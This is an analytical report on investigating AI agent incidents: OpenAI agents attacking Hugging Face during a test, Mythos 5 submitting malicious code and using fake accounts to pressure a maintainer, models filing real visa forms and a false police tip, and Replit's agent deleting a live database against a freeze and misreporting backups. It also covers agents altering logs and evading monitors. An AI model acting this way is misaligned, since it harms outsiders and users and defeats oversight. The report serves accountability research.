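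An agent's written reasoning can be misleading, and GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the sorting, but the conclusion doesn't rest on the reasoning alone, since agents that already had the answers had little need to steal them. A company that accepted Hugging Face's inference might respond only by hiding its answer keys better, which would not have stopped these agents.

OpenAI's account falls in between. The company described the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the attack, but also found that worries about scoring had kept many agents going after they had the answer. Its most useful contribution came from records that no outsider had. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. METR and Redwood had separately concluded that impossible tasks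 pushed agents towards cheating, so the two accounts support each other on this point.

OpenAI also traced the behaviour back to training. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings and contacted each other without permission, and the training sometimes rewarded the probing. OpenAI had not applied its system for monitoring models' written reasoning to these tests, and it found that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Both findings are more believable because they reflect badly on OpenAI, but they still come from a company investigating itself, on subjects it had excluded from the researchers' scope.

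Both reports came out on 26 August. OpenAI's ran to 37 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and drew partly on the outside researchers' work. Those researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on LessWrong, criticized the report for including almost no direct quotations from the models' reasoning and nothing on its employees' reasoning. OpenAI's accompanying blog post does quote the models more than a dozen times, but the criticism about the employees seems fair.

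### How independent was it?

One LessWrong reader argued that nobody should call the investigation independent "in any sense", because OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite the same people again. The reader praised the researchers' work but criticized OpenAI for getting credit for an independent investigation without allowing one. The reader wanted "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", required by law if necessary. Another reader thought the team was far too small and its scope far too narrow. Jackson and Ford credited OpenAI for bringing in respected outsiders, but objected that a company with so much at stake had chosen the investigators and what they saw.

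The researchers defended the investigation as an "excellent precedent". OpenAI's staff had answered questions openly during a crisis, and the company had handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited the team back to fix the gaps. Other readers agreed that the result was much better than a company report alone. That seems right, because without the outside team the public would have had weaker evidence about the motive for the attack, and perhaps none about the false entries in the transcripts.

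METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators after the next serious incident. They wrote in a footnote that these incentives had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

Readers can't tell which sentences would have been different if the researchers hadn't depended on OpenAI for data. Refusing payment did not solve this problem, because they still needed the data and would need it again. The researchers deserve credit for the footnote, but it is also the best argument against relying on invitations. NTSB investigators may have their own reasons for tact, but they don't need Boeing's permission to investigate a crash involving one of its planes.

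Cotra seems to agree with much of the criticism. According to Jackson and Ford, she wrote on the day of publication that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to bring in investigators or share data voluntarily.

### Subpoenas from the states

The attorneys general of Iowa and 14 other states, who have compulsory powers, had already written to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked the company to preserve 11 classes of records, including any internal warnings about testing and any material on its own investigation. They also demanded that it protect whistleblowers and stop tests of this kind until it could show that it had them under control. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused OpenAI of playing down the breach.

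Alabama went further on 21 August, when its attorney general opened an investigation under the state's consumer protection laws and subpoenaed all potentially relevant documents and data, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Schneier, a security specialist, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the federal law against computer hacking.

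A subpoena can cover the subjects that OpenAI kept from METR and Redwood, such as who raised concerns before July and what happened to them. But Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI broke the law. It has no duty to publish an explanation of why the agents behaved as they did, and it could settle the case without one. Its lawyers would also need a lot of technical help to understand the transcripts.

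The threat of legal action may also make OpenAI's employees less candid. OpenAI's researchers spoke to the outside team on 5 and 6 August, days after the states' letter, and again in the middle of the month. They weren't protected by any equivalent of the law that keeps NTSB reports out of damages suits. The states' request to preserve material on any internal review or investigation probably covers the private drafts that METR and Redwood gave OpenAI. Everyone involved seems to have cooperated anyway, but next time a company's lawyers might advise it not to let outsiders write such drafts.

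### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and related models in late July, and paused part of the training of its newest models. At the end of August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with access to tools. When the monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also writing clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop a test, and it is training models to stop safely when a task is impossible.

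Many of these changes closely match the failures OpenAI described. The 30-minute rule, for instance, would have put some pressure on the staff on call on 27 June to stop the test, if that alert had counted as severe. The outside investigation's contribution is less clear. OpenAI had begun locking down the model before the researchers arrived, and their agreement kept them from assessing the company's plans. They may have influenced OpenAI's thinking about impossible tasks and cooperation between agents, but OpenAI's own staff were working on the same transcripts.

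Nobody outside OpenAI had a duty to track whether it kept its promises, whereas the NTSB's staff track what happens to its safety recommendations. The changes also applied only to OpenAI, although any developer that tests agents on impossible tasks could have a similar incident.

### Assessors who stay

The clearest development since August has been in outside evaluators' access to developers. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

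OpenAI then published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in mid-November, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic's terms look better for an investigator than those METR and Redwood accepted in July, which let OpenAI redact anything that wasn't public. OpenAI's new terms may be a smaller improvement, depending on how much it treats as confidential. The bigger gain in both cases is time, because assessors who already know a company's systems and staff could start work on the day of an incident. They might also notice a warning that would otherwise be missed. With access to the right alerts, somebody from METR could have asked on 27 June why the test was still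 running.

However, the comparison with bank examiners overstates the AI assessors' independence and authority. A bank can't send its examiners away, because the law gives the regulator a right to inspect it. The AI assessors work under an agreement with the company, and they will want to renew it. They also have no right to records held by anyone else, so to investigate another attack like this one, they would have to ask the victim for its logs.

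## The UK AI Security Institute incident and Anthropic's search of its own records

In July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack, another AI model went beyond the limits of a hacking test and acted against strangers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, was running this test on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. AISI and Anthropic both investigated the incident, and they published their findings on 23 October. Anthropic had also been searching its own testing records, where it found further incidents, including one in which one of its models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

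### A test connected to the internet

In a common kind of hacking exercise, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it access to the real internet, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

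On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems and contained the activity in about an hour, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI then found 19 unsanctioned actions, meaning actions outside the intended scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs were among Mythos 5's 43. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took at least one of the other two.

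In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software to reach the people who install it. It submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI found no real-world harm.

AISI had contributed to the problem. According to Cyber Daily, it acknowledged that it had misconfigured the exercise, leaving no apparent solution, and that this had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. It also hadn't told the models to avoid manipulating people, because it had assumed their training made this unnecessary. OpenAI's agents had likewise been working on tasks that none of its models had ever solved. An investigation body that had examined both cases could have warned everyone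 else who runs such tests.

### What each side could see

AISI had designed the test, so it had the transcripts and knew the exact setup. It could also read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and run them with their cyber safeguards off. Few deployers could get either kind of access. But AISI lacked Anthropic's detailed information about how Mythos 5 was trained.

The two organisations agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without the sensitive details. They then investigated somewhat different questions. AISI had noticed that Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined how consistently the model made this mistake, whether the mistake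 explained the attack, and whether it was a reasonable conclusion from the evidence. They also tested whether other models would behave the same way. Anthropic used the nine runs to assess Mythos 5's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as intended. It examined the worst transcript in depth and then the other eight.

The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about why newer models behaved better. One explanation is that Anthropic improved its training, and the other is that newer models are quicker to suspect a test.

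The two organisations' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately, because they read the same transcripts and discussed their findings as they went. AISI has also given METR the transcripts for an independent review. METR will at least be checking the work of two organisations, whereas in the Hugging Face case it mainly saw what OpenAI supplied.

### Restarting the run

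METR and Redwood could not replay the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had restricted access to the model. AISI still had access to Mythos 5, so it could test its explanations by experiment.

A long task produces more text than a model can process at once, so the software has the model summarise its work from time to time and continue from the summary. AISI took the summary that Mythos 5 would have been working from just before it submitted the malicious code. The researchers could then edit the summary, restart the model from it, and see whether the model acted differently when given different information.

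They kept the restarted model off the internet. A second model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, invented realistic responses from websites and tools, using information from the original transcripts. Each run could last up to 50 turns.

The researchers wrote 16 clarifications to add to the summary in different combinations. Some corrected a piece of evidence that Mythos 5 had misread, for example by noting that the maintainer's account had existed long before the exercise. Others stated that the maintainer was outside the scope of the exercise, or that an attack would affect real people. The researchers ran each model 25 times with no clarifications, 25 times with two, and so on up to 16, for a total of 225 runs per model. In separate trials, they stopped and asked the model whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

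With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking was out of scope and would harm somebody. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it carried on with the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications in place. The replay makes it hard to believe that the model had honestly mistaken a real person for a fictional one, a more innocent explanation that the original transcript could have supported.

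Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 was engaging in "motivated reasoning", favouring whatever conclusion let it finish the task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for saying no. The most common was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. If Mythos 5 had only been careless, some of its errors should have supported the view that the maintainer was real.

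In a final variation, the researchers kept the 16 clarifications and added a section telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues rightly call this concerning, but the instruction also stopped 22 runs that would probably have continued without it. This is some of the best evidence about AISI's own part in the incident, because the original test had no such instruction and a plain one might well have prevented the attack. However, the researchers didn't test the instruction without the clarifications.

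### What newer models did

AISI ran the same replay on other models. In its main comparison of seven models, all but Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between words and actions in just three models, all Anthropic's.

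The researchers also used software to generate 100 different simulated scenarios to find out whether the behaviour was limited to one exercise. Each scenario began with a summary of earlier failed attempts at a hacking challenge.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Share that tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
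| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

Some of the low figures are less reassuring than they look. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, the main reason stated in its output was a practical obstacle, not the harm the attack might do. Opus 4.8 ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so it might have gone further with more space.

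Anthropic's newer models improved a lot, but suspicion of an alignment test also appeared much more often in their runs. It appeared in only 2 per cent of Mythos 5's runs. AISI concluded that it couldn't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. The suspicion of being tested may explain the better behaviour.

OpenAI's models showed the opposite trend. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already found that it attacked more often than its predecessors. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's output also described its tool results as fabricated. It may have attacked because no real people appeared to be at risk, so the 32 per cent figure could overstate how often it would attack on a live network. For the same reason, AISI left it out of the main replay results.

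### The right model and the right settings

An investigator who replayed the incident with Mythos 5.1 instead of Mythos 5 would probably have concluded that the attack was a fluke. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code once in 300 runs, while Mythos 5 did so in three runs out of five. Investigators would therefore have to secure the version involved in the incident before the developer retired it.

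The settings also matter, including the safeguards, the amount of reasoning the model may do, and whether investigators see that reasoning in full or in summary. The summaries contained a refusal to continue in the original transcript and in 15 to 45 per cent of AISI's replays with summarised reasoning, depending on the model. AISI thinks these refusals came from a separate model that writes the summaries, not from the model doing the task. An investigator who saw only the summaries might have reported that Mythos 5 refused to attack and then attacked anyway.

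A replay can't establish exactly what happened in the original run, even with the right model. AISI replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "personas", in every version it tested, so none of the 225 runs used quite the text that Mythos 5 had written. Mythos 5 had also begun acting against the maintainer by the time it wrote the summary, so the replay tested whether the model would stop rather than why it had started. AISI counted preparing for an attack as continuing it, so a run counted as continuing didn't necessarily end in a completed attack.

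A replay also cannot show why the model attacked in July. Much of the evidence about motive came from Mythos 5's own reasoning and answers. AISI suspects that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it finish its tasks. The researchers admit that their evidence is indirect, because they lacked the training data and experiments that might settle the question. A public investigator would need the power to demand the training data, or a developer willing to run the experiments under supervision.

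AISI also depended on Anthropic's technology to investigate Anthropic's model. Opus 5, one of the models being compared, simulated the outside world and sorted the results. Anthropic had also published the tool that ran the simulations. None of this suggests that the results are wrong, and they are unflattering to Anthropic. But an unrelated model could have re-sorted a sample of the transcripts with little extra work, both here and in the Hugging Face investigation.

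### A public body with something to lose

AISI ran the test in which the model misbehaved. A government agency seems a natural choice to investigate when a company runs the test, but any investigation by AISI would have to cover its own decisions. It had connected the test to the internet, set an exercise with no apparent solution and left out an instruction that might have prevented the attack. AISI therefore had a strong reason to focus on the model's failings rather than its own.

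AISI was fairly open about its mistakes. It disclosed the incident a week after detecting it and searched about 40,000 of its old transcripts for similar behaviour. It no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. But the October investigation covered only alignment, and AISI described its security changes separately. The researchers varied what Mythos 5 knew about its target but not whether the exercise had a solution. An outsider would probably have wanted to test that early, since both AISI and OpenAI had linked impossible tasks to the behaviour.

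AISI also has a relationship with developers to protect. It tests some models before release and with safeguards off, which requires the developers' cooperation.

Housing a British AI investigation body in AISI would repeat the problem that Congress addressed when it took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation. The FAA, which is part of that department, ran the control tower in Washington, so people would not have accepted its verdict on the collision as final. The case for using AISI is that few other public organisations could have carried out this replay. But a separate body could borrow AISI's researchers, as the NTSB borrows experts from its parties, and treat AISI as a party when AISI's tests go wrong.

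### Incidents that nobody was looking for

AISI's security team caught the Mythos 5 incident because data was leaving its network. Anthropic learned of several others only by reading old transcripts.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems in three incidents during cyber tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering files for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic might have taken much longer to find it without an outside investigation to prepare for.

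The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the software flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. For an initial eight weeks, Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed staff to share confidential information. These terms were much better than OpenAI's six days and fixed dates.

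In October Anthropic disclosed another group of unintended actions. During testing, a model had to complete a mock-up of an official US form. The mock-up didn't load, so the model went to the State Department's website and used the real form. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

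Another model sent the false tip to Philadelphia's police through a website about unsolved murders. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police received the tip on 18 July, according to local reporting cited in Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reported that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and notified the department on 7 October. The police criticised the company for taking roughly two months to detect and report it. The tip doesn't seem to have diverted officers from other work, but a more convincing one could have sent detectives after an innocent person.

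Hugging Face knew that somebody had attacked it, but the Philadelphia police had no obvious reason to think that a machine had written the tip in their files. Twenty unfinished visa applications would also not look unusual to a department that handles millions. An investigator who subpoenaed both organisations' records could not have identified the sender, because only Anthropic had records that did.

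Finding such incidents depends on what a developer chooses to search for. Anthropic published the results of its search of 481 million transcripts on 9 September, weeks before it detected the tip. A search for break-ins could easily miss a model filling in a public web form, so the later discovery doesn't necessarily contradict the published results. A model's reasoning can also mislead an automated search. Anthropic found that its monitoring system would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning included a justification for its actions.

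Outsiders have little influence over any of this. In a follow-up letter about the July disclosures, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, was still asking whether Anthropic had collected network logs from its tests and who, if anyone, was responsible for reading them. An investigation body would need the power to order a search and to obtain the results. It could also test the search by adding invented transcripts of different kinds of misconduct to the records and counting how many the search found.

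After Anthropic's October disclosure, the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. In the Philadelphia case, immediate disclosure would have shortened the gap between late September and 7 October. It would not have shortened the two months before that, when Anthropic had the transcript but hadn't yet found it.

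## The Replit database deletion: evidence split between deployer and developer

The hacking tests of July 2026 took place inside organisations that could read their own transcripts. An investigation body would more often have to investigate ordinary products built by several companies. In July 2025, a coding agent run by Replit, a software company, deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it not to change anything. He recovered the data, and the harm was small. But a full explanation would have required records from about four companies besides his own, and nobody outside those companies appears to have asked for any.

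### The code freeze

Replit's customers build software by describing what they want in plain English, a practice called vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, who started SaaStr, a community for founders of business software companies, spent more than 100 hours building an app this way and posted about it as he went. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The next day he complained that its agent was covering up bugs with fake data and false reports, and then that it had deleted his database, according to a Register article in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025).

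The database held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing. A file of standing instructions also required it to show him every proposed change and wait for permission, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. After the deletion, the agent told him the data could not be recovered because it had destroyed every version. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. He later described the product as a demo app, though the data was real.

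Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had "deleted data from the production database" (the one with the live data) and wrote that this should never be possible, Fortune (2025) reported. Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from Lemkin's screenshots of the agent's answers to his questions. In one answer, the agent said it had run `npm run db:push` without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty.

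This is weak evidence, although news reports treated it as a confession. A language model explaining an earlier action can produce a plausible story from whatever is in the conversation, and this one had also given Lemkin false information about his backups. The command the agent ran typically changes a database's structure to match an app's code, and can delete data in the process. But if the database already appeared empty before the agent ran it, something else may have emptied the database, or the agent may have looked in the wrong place. A log of the database's activity would probably resolve this quickly, but neither Replit nor Lemkin seems to have published one. The Stack pointed out that Lemkin also didn't post his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events.

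### Whose model was it?

Replit's agent ran on a model that Anthropic had trained. Replit (2025) announced in May that the agent used Claude Sonnet 4. The Stack reported that Lemkin had used both Sonnet 4 and a larger model, Claude Opus 4. According to heise online, the agent had apparently switched from Opus to Sonnet, for reasons of cost and performance, by the time it gave its explanation. The command therefore probably came from Sonnet 4, although the public accounts don't prove it.

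At least two more companies were probably involved. Replit bought access to Claude through Google Cloud, according to Anthropic's *Replit democratizes software development with Claude on Google Cloud's Vertex AI*. Until December 2025, Replit kept its customers' development databases with Neon, a specialist database company, according to Replit's documentation.

Anthropic was the developer and Replit the deployer, but the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists Replit as both and omits Anthropic. Someone searching the database for failures of Anthropic's models could easily miss this incident. The database's guide for editors defines a developer as anyone who produced all or part of the system, so Anthropic arguably belongs in the entry.

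### What Replit changed

Within days, Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate customers' development databases from their live ones. Lemkin had not realised that he was using the same database for both. A Replit spokesperson said customers had always been able to separate the two but had needed to set this up themselves, according to a Cyber Express article in the AI Incident Database's *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025).

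On 1 August Replit gave the agent access to the company's documentation (Replit, 2025), which might have prevented the false answer about backups. On 5 September it added a planning mode, in which customers can discuss work with the agent before it builds anything, according to its release notes (Replit, 2025). The agent can now read most customers' live data but can't modify it. When a customer publishes an update that could remove live data, Replit flags the change and asks for approval.

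The separation was the right repair, and Replit could make it without knowing why the model hadn't followed its instructions, because an agent without permission to change a database can't delete it, whatever the model does. After the Washington collision, the FAA similarly moved the helicopters away from the runway instead of relying on pilots to be more careful.

An outside investigator might still have asked for more. SaaStr noted that a planning mode doesn't enforce a code freeze. In a related weakness, customers' copies of older apps shared a database with the originals, so a change meant for one could affect the other. Replit didn't shut down these shared databases until June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin lost his data.

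Masad said Replit was conducting a full postmortem. The company published a blog post about separating databases, but it doesn't seem to have published the postmortem. No regulator or independent body appears to have investigated.

That is normal for AI incidents. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news reports. They noted that since the database began recording official responses from the companies involved, only 5.8 per cent of new incidents had received one. They contrasted this with the Uber crash in Tempe, where another researcher could identify 24 separate sources of risk because official investigators had published the details.

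### Five sets of records

For the Replit deletion, the evidence was probably spread across the customer and four companies.

| Who | Likely records | What an investigator could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Lemkin (user) | The conversation and his screenshots | What he asked for and what the agent told him |
| Replit (deployer) | System instructions, tool permissions, log of the agent's actions | Whether the freeze instruction reached the model, and what could have blocked the command |
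| Neon (database host) | Database activity and backups | What deleted the records, and when |
| Google Cloud (API provider) | Times of requests, model versions | Which model issued the command, and whether any requests failed |
| Anthropic (developer) | Weights, training history, reports from other deployers | How often the model does this, why, and where else it has happened |

Replit's record of the model's exact input is probably the most important piece of evidence. Users see one continuous conversation, but the deployer's software decides what to send to the model each time, and in a long session it may shorten or drop older messages. Lemkin could prove that he typed a warning, but not that it was still in the model's input when the model issued the command. If the software had dropped the warning, Replit would have to fix the software, but if the model received the warning and did not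 follow it, Anthropic would need to find out why.

Even what Lemkin warned the agent about is unclear. According to SaaStr, he repeated the freeze instruction eleven times in capital letters. The Register quotes him about eleven warnings in capitals just after describing a different complaint, that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. He may have meant either or both, and the full conversation would show which.

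Like Volvo's data in the Tempe case, Neon's records would be a valuable check, because neither Replit nor its agent had written them.

### Half of the evidence

If Anthropic had given investigators the weights of Sonnet 4 and Replit had given them nothing, the investigators would have had to invent the system instructions, tools and database. They might have shown that the model sometimes runs destructive commands, but not that it deleted the real database for the same reasons.

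Investigators would have done better with cooperation from Replit alone. They could have established that the agent had permission to delete live data and that nothing enforced the freeze, which is enough to justify the main repair. They could also have rebuilt Lemkin's session, but only with a different model, which might have behaved as differently from the original as Mythos 5 and its successor did from each other.

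With evidence from both the deployer and the developer, investigators could restart the agent a thousand times from the moment before the command. They could remove the freeze instruction, fill the database with records, or tell the agent that customers depend on the data. If the agent ran the command about equally often with and without the freeze instruction, advising users to write firmer instructions would not help.

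Investigators would also want to know whether the same fault had caused other incidents. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by a founder who posts as lifeof_jer, describes a later deletion by Cursor, another coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds and a single request to the hosting company, Railway, and it destroyed the backups too. This agent also produced a written "confession".

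Both models came from Anthropic, so something in Anthropic's training may make them too ready to take drastic action. Or the two deployers may have given their agents too much power, in which case another developer's model could have done the same. Investigators could compare these explanations by running several models in both deployers' set-ups, but the deployers and the models' developers would have to cooperate.

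Public catalogues can help find candidates for such a comparison. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 events involving AI agents and labelled them by mechanism and outcome. A generative AI agent acted in 336 of them, and 81 of those involved actual harm. The researchers warn that this share reflects what people choose to disclose, not how risky agents are. Anthropic should have a better overview of its own models' failures, but only if deployers report them.

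### Querying, inspecting and copying

An investigator rarely needs every kind of access to a model. Querying the model, which means sending it inputs and reading its outputs, is enough to replay Lemkin's session if the developer provides the right version and settings.

Ezell and colleagues think investigators may sometimes need to examine a model's internals, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, to learn which concepts explain its behaviour. In the Replit case, they might look for signs that the model had distinguished a live database from a test one before it issued the command. The methods are still immature, so the results would be suggestive at best. The developer could provide this access on its own premises, or through a special API with technical support, while keeping control of the weights.

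Having their own copy of the model helps investigators most when they can't trust or rely on the developer. They could run tests without revealing which ones, alter the model to test a theory about its training, or continue after the developer had withdrawn it. But the copy could be stolen, and a government office may protect it less well than the developer does. That risk would be out of proportion to a deleted database. It would be better to order the developer to preserve the model and run the investigators' tests on request. The order would have to cover running the model as well as preserving it, because OpenAI preserved the model behind the Hugging Face attack and still nobody could use it.

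Investigators could pursue some questions about a model without any of this. If Anthropic's training records showed that the company had rewarded the model for finishing coding tasks, whether or not the model asked permission, investigators would have a good lead before running any tests.

### What researchers want companies to keep

Ezell and colleagues group the causes of an agent's failure into three kinds. System factors come from how companies built the agent, and contextual factors come from its task, tools and information. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts, though the term doesn't imply a human-like mind. The deletion could involve all three, with the shared database as a system factor, the empty query result as a contextual factor, and the decision to run a command instead of asking as a cognitive error.

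To tell these causes apart, the researchers want companies to store the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and version numbers. For each tool, they want records of its state before and after the agent used it, any errors, and how the agent got access. They also recommend logging changes to each version of the model and the software around it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) includes terminal commands, tool outputs and error codes in its definition of a log. Those records alone might have been enough to establish what happened to Lemkin's data.

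*Beyond Predictable Paths*, which draws on 23 experts, concentrates on attacks against agents, but its list also suits accidents. The list adds what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, and whose identity it used for each action. It also distinguishes the autonomy designers intended an agent to have from the autonomy it had in practice. Lemkin thought his agent needed his permission to act, but it could act without it.

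The experts want companies to store much of this in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed, because an agent might change its own logs, as some OpenAI agents did. They admit that it is unclear how much activity before and after an incident companies should keep records of. Deployers may also lack some evidence because, according to Sidhu and colleagues, they may be unable to monitor all the context that users provide.

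### How the evidence disappears

Lemkin reported the deletion on 18 July. Under its 30-day default at the time, Anthropic would have deleted its copy of the conversation by about 17 August, before Replit released its planning mode. Anthropic may never have had a copy, because Replit accessed the model through Google Cloud.

If the developer has agreed to store none of a deployer's data, the deployer's own logs may be the only record of what the model received. Ezell and colleagues suggest restricting who can have such agreements. They also want companies to keep logs for longer when an agent does riskier work, which clearly seems to include work where it can change a live database.

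Repairs can also destroy evidence. Replit's documentation at the time warned that a rollback discards the agent's conversation context along with any changes to the database. By recovering his data, Lemkin may have removed evidence from his workspace that could help explain the deletion. Replit may have kept another copy, but an investigator would have had to ask for it quickly. Today, Replit permanently deletes a live database seven days after a customer removes it.

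The product also changes. Replit announced the move to Sonnet 4, but a customer may not notice when an agent switches models during a session. By 2026 Replit's agent was running on two newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic. If the agent behaved well when given Lemkin's prompts now, that would reveal almost nothing about July 2025, because the models, the permissions and the kind of database have all changed.

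A developer can keep a model's weights after retiring it. But an order to preserve evidence should also cover the settings, and the deployer's instructions and code as they stood on the day of the incident. Otherwise investigators may have the right model but be unable to recreate the conditions it ran in.

### Europe's six-month rule

The European Union's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs. It calls a company that puts an AI system on the market a "provider", so Replit would be the provider of its agent and Lemkin's company would be the deployer. Anthropic would be the provider of the underlying model.

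Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) require systems that the Act classes as high-risk to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and require both providers and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as education and the administration of justice, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law.

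Six months would be much better than 30 days, but the rule probably wouldn't have covered Lemkin's project. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, because that depends largely on their intended use. A general coding tool does not obviously fit any of the listed uses. If someone used the same agent to build exam-marking software, that software might qualify as high-risk even if the agent did not.

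The rule also leaves out much of what an investigator would need. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that the Act doesn't specify records of tool calls, memory or delegation between agents, and that six months of records may be too short for an attack prepared gradually. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in what the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer know, and doubt that duties to disclose information along the chain are enough to close them.

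### Privacy and trade secrets

More complete logs expose more personal data. Lemkin's logs would have included everything he typed over more than 100 hours, and perhaps the details of 1,206 executives who had never used Replit. Under European privacy law, companies should keep no more personal data than they need. Replacing names with codes helps, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes recover the identities.

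Companies have secrets to protect too, including their system instructions and the code around the model. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports and letting investigators see the rest on request. They acknowledge that the public would then have to trust the few people who have seen all the evidence.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* describes a more unusual danger, in which an attacker causes an incident to force a company's secrets into the resulting report. Its experts therefore separate what companies record from what anyone publishes. They suggest different levels of detail for the public, people reproducing the incident, and courts. Standard reports would use broad categories instead of narrative so readers couldn't identify the companies or people involved.

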